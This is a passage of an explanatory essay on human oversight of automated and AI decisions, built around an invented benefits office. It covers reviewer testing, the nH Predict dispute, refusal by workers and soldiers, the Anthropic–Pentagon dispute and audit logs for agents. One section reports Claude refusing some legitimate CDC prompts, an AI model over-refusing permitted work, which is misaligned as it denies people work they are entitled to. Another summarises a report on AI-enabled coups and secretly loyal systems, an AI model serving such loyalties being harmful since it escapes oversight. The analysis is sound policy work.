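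The interval treats the 200 cases as independent. If two of the ten reviewers made most of the mistakes, the uncertainty about the whole team is greater than the formula gives. The director can also learn very little about any one reviewer from this test. With 20 planted errors each, someone who caught 12 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 40% to 80%, so the director should not use the results to rank or discipline people.

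Having reviewers record their own figure before they see the agent's helps to explain why they miss errors. Suppose reviewers caught 68 of 100 errors when they recorded a figure first, and 52 of 100 when they saw the agent's figure from the start. The difference of 16 points, with an interval from about 3 to 29, suggests that the office should show the agent's figure later. Suppose also that the reviewers who recorded a figure first had the correct debt in 80 of their 100 cases, but gave it up in 12 of those after seeing the agent's figure. Those 12 cases are clear examples of automation bias. In the 20 cases where the reviewer never found the error, a better screen, more time or more training is likely to help more than a warning about trusting machines.

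The 200 correct cases are needed because a reviewer who rejected every demand would catch all the planted errors. Suppose reviewers wrongly changed four of these correct demands, or 2%. Among the 27,600 correct demands they review in a year, that would mean about 550 new mistakes, compared with the 1,440 they put right. With only four such cases, the true rate could be as high as 5%. At slightly more than that, reviewers would introduce as many mistakes as they removed, and accuracy would no longer be a reason to keep the reviews. Before ending them, the office would have to consider whom the mistakes hurt, because wrongly cancelling a debt costs the office money but wrongly increasing one harms a claimant.

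### What an override rate leaves out

Offices often report how frequently their reviewers reject the AI's proposals, because the software counts this automatically. That rate alone is almost no evidence of whether the reviewers really decide. In the invented figures below, each reviewer handles 1,000 demands, and the agent has improved by the time reviewer C starts work.

| Reviewer | Wrong demands in the pile | Override rate | Rejected demands that were wrong | Wrong demands approved |
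|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 8% | 64 of 80 | 16 |
| B | 80 | 8% | 6 of 80 | 74 |
| C | 10 | 1% | 10 of 10 | 0 |

A and B have the same override rate, but B does no better than someone who rejects demands at random. C has the lowest rate and the best record. The American judges in Green's review and the professionals in the Gaudeul experiment often overrode their systems, but neither group reliably protected people from bad decisions.

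Agreement proves just as little, although the parole experiment used it to measure automation bias. Green makes a related criticism of regulators' guidance that treats very frequent agreement as a sign that the machine really decides. He thinks urging officials to disagree more often looks like quality control but doesn't correct the errors. Reviewers with a 5% rejection target could meet it by rejecting every twentieth demand. A sudden change in the rejection rate is still worth investigating. If it drops from 8% to 2% in a month when neither the agent nor the caseload has changed, the reviewers may have stopped reading.

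### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

If planted errors are cruder than real ones, reviewers might catch them and still miss the subtle ones. Reviewers may also learn to recognise test cases, or work more carefully because they know tests exist. Officials can plant only the errors they can think of, and the most harmful errors may be ones nobody has imagined.

The error rate matters too. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main part of the mammogram experiment were wrong, compared with 8% of the debts in the reviewers' queue. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites the error rate and the simulated system among its reasons for not applying the radiologists' results directly to practice. Psychologists have found that people miss more of what they rarely encounter. When Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images for tools in 2005, participants missed 7% of the tools when half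 the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. A half-day test in which every third case is wrong could therefore make reviewers look better than they are. Spreading 200 planted errors over six months of ordinary work raises the share of wrong cases only slightly.

The office can make the planted errors more realistic by copying real ones. When a claimant wins an appeal, officials can change the personal details and put the case back in the queue with the same mistake. This misses mistakes that nobody appealed against, so the office also needs to investigate a random sample of approved demands from scratch. If reviewers really catch 60% of errors, about 3.4% of the demands they approve are wrong, and a sample of 500 should contain around 17 errors. If investigators find 40, the planted errors were too easy to spot or the agent makes more mistakes than the office thought.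 At two hours per case, this would take 1,000 hours, enough time to review 2,000 debts properly.

Planted errors are more likely to be too easy than too hard, so a bad result is more informative than a good one. Reviewers who miss 40% of obvious mix-ups between two people will not do better with hidden ones, but reviewers who catch 95% may still miss kinds of error the test left out. Comparisons between results are also more reliable than the absolute figures. If reviewers catch 52% of errors with one screen and 68% with another, the second screen is probably better even if both figures are too high.

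### Decisions without a right answer

Decisions on hardship waivers have no correct answer, so the office cannot test reviewers by planting errors in them. It can instead use the method of the October trial and give each closed hardship case to several officials with a draft from the agent. A coin flip determines whether the draft argues for waiving the debt or collecting it. If officials waive 70% of the debts when the draft favours a waiver and 40% when it opposes one, the draft has shifted the waiver rate by 30 percentage points, even if the officials believe they decided independently.

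The office should run this test only on closed cases, since no claimant's debt should depend on random assignment. If the drafts have a large effect, the agent can stop recommending an outcome and only collect the documents, or it can set out the best argument for each side, as Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest. The office should then repeat the test, because an agent that only selects and orders the documents may still influence the decision.

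## Protecting people's ability to refuse

A reviewer can do well on these tests and still approve a demand she believes is wrong, because rejecting it could cost her a bonus or start an argument with her manager. Four groups of people may have reason to refuse an AI decision, and each faces different obstacles.

| Who refuses | Legal protection | What makes refusal usable | How it becomes empty |
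|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer who rejects an output | The AI Act's power to disregard a high-risk system's output, once it applies | Rejecting takes no more effort or risk than approving | Targets and forms penalise disagreement |
| A worker or soldier who won't carry out an order | Safety and whistleblower laws; for soldiers, the duty to disobey clearly criminal orders | Somewhere to take the objection, and no punishment for raising it | Someone else, or a machine, does the job |
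| A person who won't be subject to a machine's decision | Article 22 of the GDPR; from 2027, California's privacy rules | A person decides afresh before the harm occurs | Silence counts as consent, or the human route takes months |
| A supplier that won't allow a use | Freedom of contract; in the United States, also freedom of speech | The customer can buy elsewhere and leaves it at that | The customer retaliates, or a rival accepts the terms |

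### When overriding pays

A simple model shows how incentives affect a reviewer. Let *p* be the probability, in her judgment, that the AI is wrong. Let *A* be the blame she expects for approving a wrong output and *R* the blame for rejecting a correct one. Approving costs her *p* × *A* on average, and rejecting costs her (1 − *p*) × *R*. If she wants to avoid blame, she rejects the output when

*p* > *R* / (*A* + *R*).

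If an employee's managers blame her equally for wrongly overriding the AI and for wrongly following it, she overrides it when she is more than 50% sure it is wrong. If they punish a mistaken override three times as hard, she overrides it only when she is more than 75% sure.

Suppose the reviewers at the invented benefits office see 1,000 demands in a year that they consider 60% likely to be wrong, and their estimate is accurate. If they are blamed equally for wrong approvals and wrong rejections, they reject all 1,000, which stops 600 wrong demands and loses 400 valid ones. With the same information but a 75% threshold for rejection, they approve all 1,000, and 600 people receive a wrong demand.

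Managers can raise the threshold without meaning to. A mistaken rejection soon shows up in the figures as uncollected money, but a mistaken approval is discovered only if somebody complains. If people complain about one mistaken approval in ten, *A* shrinks to a tenth of its official size, and the threshold under supposedly equal penalties rises to 1/1.1, or 91%. Extra work also raises the threshold. If rejecting a demand requires a tedious form whose burden on the reviewer is *k*, she rejects only when *p* > (*R* + *k*) / (*A* + *R*). With *A* and *R* both equal to 1 and *k* equal to 0.5, the threshold is 75%, so the form discourages her as much as tripling the penalty for a mistaken rejection would.

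The office shouldn't always blame reviewers equally for approving a wrong demand and rejecting a correct one. If a wrong demand does three times as much harm as an uncollected debt, reviewers should reject any demand they think is at least 25% likely to be wrong.

The model leaves out conscience, and some people will reject a bad decision whatever the consequences for themselves. It also takes *p* as given, but automation bias lowers *p*, and better incentives don't help a reviewer who never noticed the mistake. They also don't make a reviewer's overrides accurate, as the American judges in Green's review showed.

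### nH Predict

Pressure on staff who work between an algorithm and patients is well documented at UnitedHealth, an American health insurer. Its subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, which forecasts how many days of care a patient recovering from an illness or injury will need by comparing her with about six million others in a database. naviHealth's case managers handle the stays of patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance for older Americans.

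The health news site STAT obtained internal documents about these case managers. In 2022, naviHealth told them to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the forecast, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to 1%, according to an account of STAT's findings in the AI Incident Database. Those who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal. One former case manager told STAT that the company fired her for missing it and for falling behind on paperwork.

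For a patient with a forecast of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. STAT's summary, in Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, describes the 1% as an overall target, so a case manager could perhaps give one patient extra days if others left early. But for twenty patients with forecasts of 17 days each, 1% of the total 340 days is only 3.4 days to share among everyone who recovers more slowly than expected, and one infection could use them all.

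UnitedHealth and naviHealth deny that the tool decides anything. A naviHealth spokesman told KFF Health News that it helps patients and facilities plan for discharge and that its predictions "are estimates only". UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan, and that the lawsuit over the tool "has no merit".

The reply may well describe the formal procedure correctly, but it does not address the evidence about targets. If staff can lose their jobs for departing from an estimate, the estimate has considerable authority in practice. STAT reporters Ross and Herman also found that a naviHealth medical director had cited the algorithm's estimate of 16.6 days when asserting that a patient no longer met Medicare's criteria. The patient's insurer was another company that had hired naviHealth, so the case shows how naviHealth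 worked, not what UnitedHealth's own staff did.

The lawsuit began in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that the insurer used the model to make coverage decisions that were not based on patients' medical need (*Amended Complaint*, 2024).

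Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, traces the often-repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate to an allegation by the plaintiffs. They alleged that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 patients refused further care, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Those 20 patients probably had stronger cases than most, so the figure doesn't show that 90% of all denials were wrong. The low appeal rate does suggest that the company learned almost nothing from appeals about the other 9,980 denials and had little reason to correct mistakes.

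In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. Potter reports that by late September 2026 the plaintiffs had forced UnitedHealth to turn over internal information. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

### Four remedies for an office

An institution can start by ensuring that no decision takes effect just because somebody stayed silent. In the benefits office, a draft that no reviewer opens remains a draft, and cases without a reply go to an official. Some debtors will take advantage of this, so the official should look into these cases more closely rather than close them. If 5,000 claimants a year fail to reply and an official spends ten minutes on each, checking the address or telephoning, the work takes about 830 hours.

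Accepting and rejecting should also require the same paperwork. Asking for two sentences of reasons in both cases is more useful than dropping the form for rejections, because the office can then learn why reviewers disagree with the agent. At two minutes each, giving reasons for 30,000 reviews takes 1,000 hours, enough time for 2,000 proper reviews. An office short of staff might instead ask for reasons in a random tenth of cases, whichever way the reviewer decides.

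*Stop authority* lets one person halt the whole system without first getting permission. The benefits office's mandate already gives every reviewer this power, but a reviewer may not dare to use it if she has to justify a day without letters. Stopping unnecessarily for a day delays 400 demands worth €480,000 and probably loses little of that money. If the agent has a fault, waiting a day to stop it may let it send 400 wrong demands. The probability of a fault that justifies stopping should therefore be far below 50%, and the director should say so in writing before anyone needs to stop the agent.

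Protection from retaliation is the hardest to provide, because a manager can usually find another reason for a poor appraisal. The EU's Whistleblower Directive helps by making the employer prove that a sanction was unrelated to the worker's report, and the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. But the protection doesn't cover a reviewer who merely declines to sign, because that is not reporting a breach. An office can partly fill this gap by barring managers from counting rejections in appraisals.

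### Opting out and appealing to a person

The woman with the €1,200 letter has no control over the reviewers' incentives. She needs a way to have a person decide her case. California will soon test one version of this on a large scale. Businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including those about jobs, loans, housing and education, must comply with new duties from 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The National Law Review explains that people will be able to opt out of automated decisions in certain contexts and find out how a business used the technology in a decision about them.

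California's rules on automated decision-making cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* notes that decisions with "human involvement" fall outside them. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency defends this limit by arguing that use without human involvement carries the higher risk. A lender that dismissed staff for departing from a credit score would have trouble arguing that its staff had authority to change decisions. But a rejected borrower cannot see the lender's internal targets, so someone with the power to demand documents would have to find them.

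A business can also refuse people an opt-out if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who can reverse the decision. There are further exceptions for some decisions about hiring, admissions and the allocation of work. An appeal protects people less than an opt-out does, because the machine's decision takes effect first and the person has to act to undo it. A business generally has 45 days to answer an appeal and can extend this to 90 (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2026), so a flat may be rented to someone else before the rejected applicant gets an answer.

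Few people appeal even when their chances are good. Potter cites figures showing that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance in 2023. Patients appealed against about 12% of these refusals and won more than 80% of the appeals. Their appeals reversed at least 300,000 refusals, but about 2.8 million went unchallenged. At the same rates, the benefits office's claimants would appeal against about 307 of the 2,560 wrong debts that its reviewers leave standing and get about 246 cancelled.

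An institution can raise these numbers cheaply by printing a telephone number and a one-line objection on the first page of the letter and suspending collection while an official reviews the case. It should also publish how long the human route takes. If a machine answers in a day and a person in eight weeks, someone who needs the money will choose the machine, whatever she thinks of it. The California rules apply to businesses, not public offices, so a benefits office there would have to adopt such measures voluntarily or under another law.

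### Workers and soldiers who decline

A bailiff who believes a debt is a mistake may not want to collect it, even though he did not review it himself. He has little legal protection if he refuses. An international labour convention of 1981 protects workers who walk away from work they reasonably believe puts life or health in imminent and serious danger, but a wrong debt rarely does that. In most countries he can lawfully refuse to commit a crime and may report wrongdoing, but he risks dismissal if he refuses an instruction only because he thinks it is unjust.

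Soldiers have a stronger duty to obey, but that duty also has a clearer limit. They must not carry out orders that are manifestly criminal, such as an order to shoot prisoners. German law also protects some refusals based on conscience. In 2003 Major Florian Pfaff refused to continue working on software for the German armed forces because he feared it would support the invasion of Iraq. A military court demoted him, but the Federal Administrative Court reversed this in 2005, finding that the constitution's protection of conscience covered his refusal. The case is unusual because Pfaff was far from any fighting. Someone who labels data or maintains a targeting system is in a similar position, and may find it even harder to learn what the system is for.

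The best-known case of a person refusing to accept a machine's judgment occurred in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty at the early-warning centre, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he knew that the system was new and unreliable, and ground radar showed no missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm.

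Petrov later said that he had thought the odds were about even, and that nobody would have criticised him for passing the alarm on. A reviewer who cared only about avoiding blame would have passed it on. His superiors did not reward him, and they reprimanded him for gaps in his log. Technical knowledge, a second source of data and a telephone line to people who would listen helped make refusal possible. The incident doesn't prove that he prevented a war, since his superiors might also have doubted the alarm. One success also can't show how often officers in his position would judge correctly.

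### Refusal as a check on rulers

When many people refuse orders, they can also stop a government. In August 1991, leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament, but the unit's officers refused. The coup collapsed within days. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police officers, tax collectors and clerks to carry out their orders, which gives those people some power over what rulers can do.

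*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove the check that soldiers and officials provide by refusing to cooperate. If AI systems can do their work, a small group no longer needs their cooperation. The report describes three dangers. Leaders could deploy AI systems that are loyal only to them. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that appear to serve everyone. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, weapons development or hacking.

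The argument depends on how much work AI can take over, and an army of machines would still need people to build, supply and repair it for some time. Rulers have also overcome refusals without AI by replacing the people who refused. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Group Army against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, and his troops went in under other officers. AI would make replacement much easier because nobody would have to find another willing general, and using software instead of people would remove witnesses who might talk to a journalist. Well before anyone attempts a coup, an office that replaces its bailiffs and clerks with AI can lose the people who might have noticed that a policy was illegal.

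Anthropic addresses this problem in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. The company asks Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands that an illegitimate seizure of power has traditionally needed. Just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks it to. Claude may decline openly, but should not lie, sabotage the work or resist being corrected or shut down. The constitution covers the general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

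### Whether machines can refuse on people's behalf

A model has some advantages over a conscript at refusing illegal orders. It has no family to threaten, it doesn't tire, and training that succeeds once gives every copy the same refusal. Testers can also check in advance how it responds to thousands of illegal orders, which no army can do with its officers.

Many copies of one model can provide much less safety than the same number of people. Suppose an illegal plan needs 100 officials, each of whom is 95% likely to go along with it. If they decide independently, the probability that all of them comply is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If they are replaced by 100 copies of a model that is also 95% likely to comply, and the copies all respond the same way, the probability is 95%. The real difference is smaller because people don't decide independently either. They watch each other and fear the same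 police. A model that refuses 99.9% of the time would be a stronger barrier than the officials, but whether it keeps refusing depends on who can retrain, replace or instruct it.

A model can also fail to recognise what it is helping to do. A plotter can split the plan into harmless-looking tasks or lie about their purpose, and the model may have no independent evidence to check, as Petrov had with radar. If its developer makes it refuse more readily, it will also refuse more legitimate work. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude in 2025, Claude refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem.

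Machine refusal also conflicts with human control, because people want an AI system to refuse an illegal order but need to be able to correct it when its judgment is wrong. Anthropic's compromise is that the system may refuse openly but not resist correction. This is sensible, but it allows someone who controls the training to remove the refusal. Machine refusal is therefore a useful addition to human refusal but a poor replacement for it. An institution that automates its enforcement should keep some steps that require people, and those people should not all report to the same superior.

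### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the United States government and Anthropic fought over who may limit a model's use after its sale. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

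The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that on 24 February Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply chain risk. He also mentioned a law he might use to compel the company to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth issued the formal designation on 3 March.

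The government argues that elected leaders and their appointees must decide, within the law, how the armed forces fight, and that a supplier with its own red lines would have a veto. Its officials said that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call the company for permission in real time when it wanted an exception. They also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, which made them doubt whether the software would keep working when they needed it. Thayer (2026), writing for a policy group close to the government's view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

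Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. It said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract. After delivering a model, the company could not see how the Pentagon used it, change it or switch it off. The government did not dispute this, but pointed out that Anthropic could still alter a later version before delivery.

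The company challenged the designation in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two laws.

| | Federal court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law aimed at sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the government, by two votes to one |
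| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Whether Anthropic is a supply chain risk | No basis to believe that it would sabotage its model | Yes, since it shapes what Claude will do, whatever its motives |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech and its right to a hearing. She noted that, the day after the designation, a senior official wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the company was a dangerous saboteur. She also stressed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes.

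The judges in Washington read the 2018 law more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that they held the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but each new version of Claude gives it another chance to restrict what the model will do. They also accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break over examining every contractor's use of Claude. This partly answers the objection that the Pentagon could have just ended its own contract, since Claude was also built into other companies' products.

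Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar argument about other contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

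The government has a strong case for not buying a product whose terms it dislikes. A company's red lines have no democratic authority, and another company might refuse for worse reasons. But the government knew these limits in advance and could go elsewhere, as it did when OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon around the same time. Losing the contract is the ordinary consequence of such a refusal. A penalty that reaches the supplier's other customers gives every supplier more reason not to refuse, much as tripling the punishment for an override gives a reviewer more reason not to override. If the majority's reading stands, suppliers can still refuse, but only those that can afford to lose their defence business, including sales through contractors, are likely to do so.

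On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings that sided with the executive since 2018. Until the full court acts, the exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force, even though the California court has set aside the parallel designation.

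## Recording who authorised each action

Suppose the woman objects to her €1,200 letter, and the benefits office shows her its log. It contains one line: "J. Weber, 11 May 2027, 14:32, demand approved." Weber is one of the ten reviewers. He may have studied her file and concluded that she owed the money, or he may have clicked a button without reading anything. The agent may also have approved the demand by itself, using his login.

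The line doesn't distinguish between which system or person acted, who permitted the action, and who understood it. An office has to record each separately, because they often involve different people.

### How Horizon's records blamed the wrong people

Britain's Horizon scandal involved conventional accounting software, not AI, but it shows what happens when investigators treat a name in a log as the answer to all of these questions. The Post Office began installing Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied and ran, in its branches in 1999. If a branch had less cash than Horizon's figures required, the Post Office blamed the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. By 2015, more than 900 people had criminal convictions based on Horizon data.

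In 2019 the High Court found that errors in Horizon could make a branch's accounts show shortfalls that did not exist. It also found that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into those accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and that some of these could look as if someone at the branch had entered them. Horizon's automatic actions could also look like the subpostmaster's own. In October 2012, after a connection failed at the branch in Lepton, Yorkshire, Horizon reversed a customer's telephone bill payment. In the data that the Post Office normally obtained from Fujitsu, the subpostmaster seemed to have reversed it himself. Helen Rose, a Post Office fraud analyst, pointed this out in an internal report in 2013.

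The accused could rarely prove that somebody or something else had acted. Fujitsu held the detailed logs, and the Post Office decided whether to request them. English courts also presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence that it had not. Parliament quashed most of the convictions by statute in 2024.

Better logs alone might not have prevented this, because the Post Office knew about some of the errors and did not disclose them to defendants. But defendants would have had a much better chance if they'd had a right to see a log that distinguished their own entries from Fujitsu's changes and Horizon's automatic corrections.

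### The record of one debt

Documenting the final action is not enough, as Bucci and Lu point out. A record also has to capture which authority the system relied on and under what conditions. For the invented €1,200 debt, it could look like this:

| Item | Entry | What someone can check |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate in force | Overpayment mandate of 1 February 2027, valid until 31 January 2028 | Whether the agent was allowed to draft this demand on that day |
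| Delegator | The director, under section 12 of the Benefits Recovery Act | Whether she held the power she passed on |
| Agents in the chain | Overpayment agent only | Whether another agent did part of the work |
| System version | Release 3.1, instructions of 12 January 2027 | Whether this is the version she approved |
| Facts used | Benefit file; wages of €1,900 for March, matched by name and postcode | Whether the facts were right and concerned this woman |
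| What the reviewer saw | The agent's summary, open for 3 minutes 50 seconds; wage record available but not opened | What he could have noticed |
| Decision | Jonas Weber approved the demand unchanged on 11 May at 14:32, from his own login | Who made the decision the law requires |

When the woman objects that she never earned the €1,900, an official works backwards through the record. It shows that Weber was on the roster of reviewers and approved the demand himself, and that the agent was running the approved version and stayed within its mandate. The official opens the stored copy of the wage record and finds another person's date of birth, so the office cancels the debt.

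Without the copy, nobody could see what the agent had relied on if the wage register's entry has been corrected since May. The entry about matching also lets the office look for other victims. It might find that the agent matched 600 people by name and postcode alone, and that 25 of the demands, including this one, were based on someone else's wages, though the other 24 people may never have objected.

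The agent should not write this record alone. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that the user's software, the agent and every service it contacts each record their own part, with a shared identifier linking the entries. The wage register would log the request it received, even if the agent reported a different one. The paper distinguishes four kinds of record: exchanges with people, actions, delegations, and changes in what the agent is permitted to do. With the last kind, an auditor can work out which permissions applied at 14:32 on 11 May, even if the director changed them a week later. The design does not help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if the operators of all the parts collude.

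### Tracking and tracing

The record shows who acted and who gave permission, but not who understood what the agent was doing. Suppose the official asks around and finds that the contractor's programmers knew the agent matched people by name and postcode, because many wage records lack a date of birth. They assumed that reviewers would check identities. The reviewers knew that they were responsible for the demands, but believed that the software compared dates of birth.

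*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) explains why it matters to record who authorised each action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven used a theory of free will to develop their account for autonomous weapons, but meant it to apply more widely. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter for its task and to the facts on which those reasons depend. If those facts changed in a way that mattered, its behaviour would change too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It succeeded only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. A good success rate therefore does not prove tracking. The benefits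 agent failed similarly, since it would have proposed the same debt whether the wages were the woman's or her namesake's.

*Tracing* means that at least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold the same person responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of programmers who know a weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets both requirements, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control even though nobody intends to misuse it. The programmers and reviewers in the benefits case were in the same position.

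A system can pass the tracking test and still fail the tracing test. Suppose the contractor makes the agent compare dates of birth and return every uncertain match to an official. The agent then passes the tracking test on this point, because it responds to the facts that matter. But it fails the tracing test if the programmers still consider errors the office's problem and no official has learned how the matching works. The demands will be right for now, but when the format of the wage register changes, nobody who knows that the matching depends on it will feel obliged to check.

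An action can pass both tests and still be wrong. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack passes both, because the weapon serves her reasons and she understands what it does. She is therefore in control, and she is plainly culpable. They also leave open whose reasons a system should follow. An agent that presses ill people for money may track the finance ministry's reasons very well but not those of the legislature that provided for hardship waivers.

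Understanding is hard to log because a signature under "I understand how this system works" proves little, and being "in a position to understand" could mean only having been sent a manual. It is more useful to record, as Dykstra suggests, what people understood, what they assumed, and who accepted the remaining uncertainty. If the office had written "the agent does not always check dates of birth" and asked a named official to accept this, she might well have asked who did check them. An office can then test that official's understanding by asking her what the agent will do in a few unusual cases.

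### A credential that names the person and the agent

To record who gave permission, other systems need a way to verify it. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a credential that links an agent to the person it acts for. It extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which already let people log in to one website with an account from another, or allow a calendar program to read their flight bookings. The credential consists of tokens, small digital documents with a signature that reveals any later change. In the benefits office, it would work like this:

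1. Eva Lindner, the director, logs in to the office's identity provider, the service that confirms to other systems who someone is. It issues a token with her identity.
2. She registers the overpayment agent with the same provider. The agent gets a token of its own, which can also state its version and known limits.
3. She signs a delegation token. This refers to the other two, so nobody can attach it to a different agent. It lists what the agent may do, such as reading wage records, and gives an expiry date and an address where others can check whether she has withdrawn it.
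4. The agent presents the tokens when it asks the wage register for a record. The register checks the signatures, the expiry date, any withdrawal and the permitted scope. If everything is in order, it supplies the record and logs that the overpayment agent asked for it on Lindner's authority.

This shows who granted the permission more reliably than a name in a log does. But the signature does not prove that Lindner understood the agent, or that the law gave her the power she delegated, since every check in the fourth step would still succeed if the Benefits Recovery Act did not exist.

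### Shared accounts and work passed on

Many organisations take the shortcut of letting the agent use an employee's account. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by the American standards agency, calls this common and warns that it creates gaps in accountability. If the overpayment agent used Weber's login to open 400 files in a day, the database would show that Weber had opened them. The office could blame him for the agent's mistakes, much as the Post Office blamed subpostmasters. Weber could also blame the agent for something he had done himself, and nobody could prove him wrong.

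Sharing an account also hides what the agent can't do. South and colleagues describe a doctor whose AI assistant logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the assistant as a doctor and gives it the full record, including a video assessment by a specialist. The assistant can only read text, so it bases its diagnosis on the rest of the record. The doctor overlooks its standard warning that it did not use all the information. If the assistant had used its own credential, which stated that it could not process video, the portal could have asked a person to watch the recording.

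The usual technical remedy is an "on-behalf-of" token, which names the user and the agent in separate fields. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that the service receiving the token can then check which user the agent is acting for.

Records get harder to keep when agents pass work on. An internet standard from 2020 lets a token name every agent in a chain, but Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, find three gaps in it. The standard does not record the limits that applied at each handover. Only the server that issues the token writes the chain, so there is no independent proof that an agent delegated the task. And the process cannot pause to ask the user for consent.

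Suppose the overpayment agent delegates to the records agent, which delegates to the payslip reader, and the reader ends up with permission to open bank statements. From the agents' names alone, an investigator cannot tell whether the overpayment agent granted this permission or the records agent added it in breach of the rule that no agent may pass on authority it lacks. Liu and colleagues propose adding an entry for each handover that records the two agents, the time and the permitted scope. The issuing server would sign the entry, and the delegating agent could also sign it. If both sign, neither can invent or deny the handover alone.

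Even a complete chain may not show that anyone permitted the result. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes problems that arise without an attacker. One agent may be allowed to read staff rotas and another to read pharmacy invoices, and a third may combine them and reveal who is ill, which nobody authorised even though each access was permitted. Permission can also end halfway through a job. If an agent reads a file at nine, loses access at ten and sends its report at eleven, the office can see this only if the time of each check was recorded. It also needs a rule on whether the report may still be used.

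### Unfinished standards

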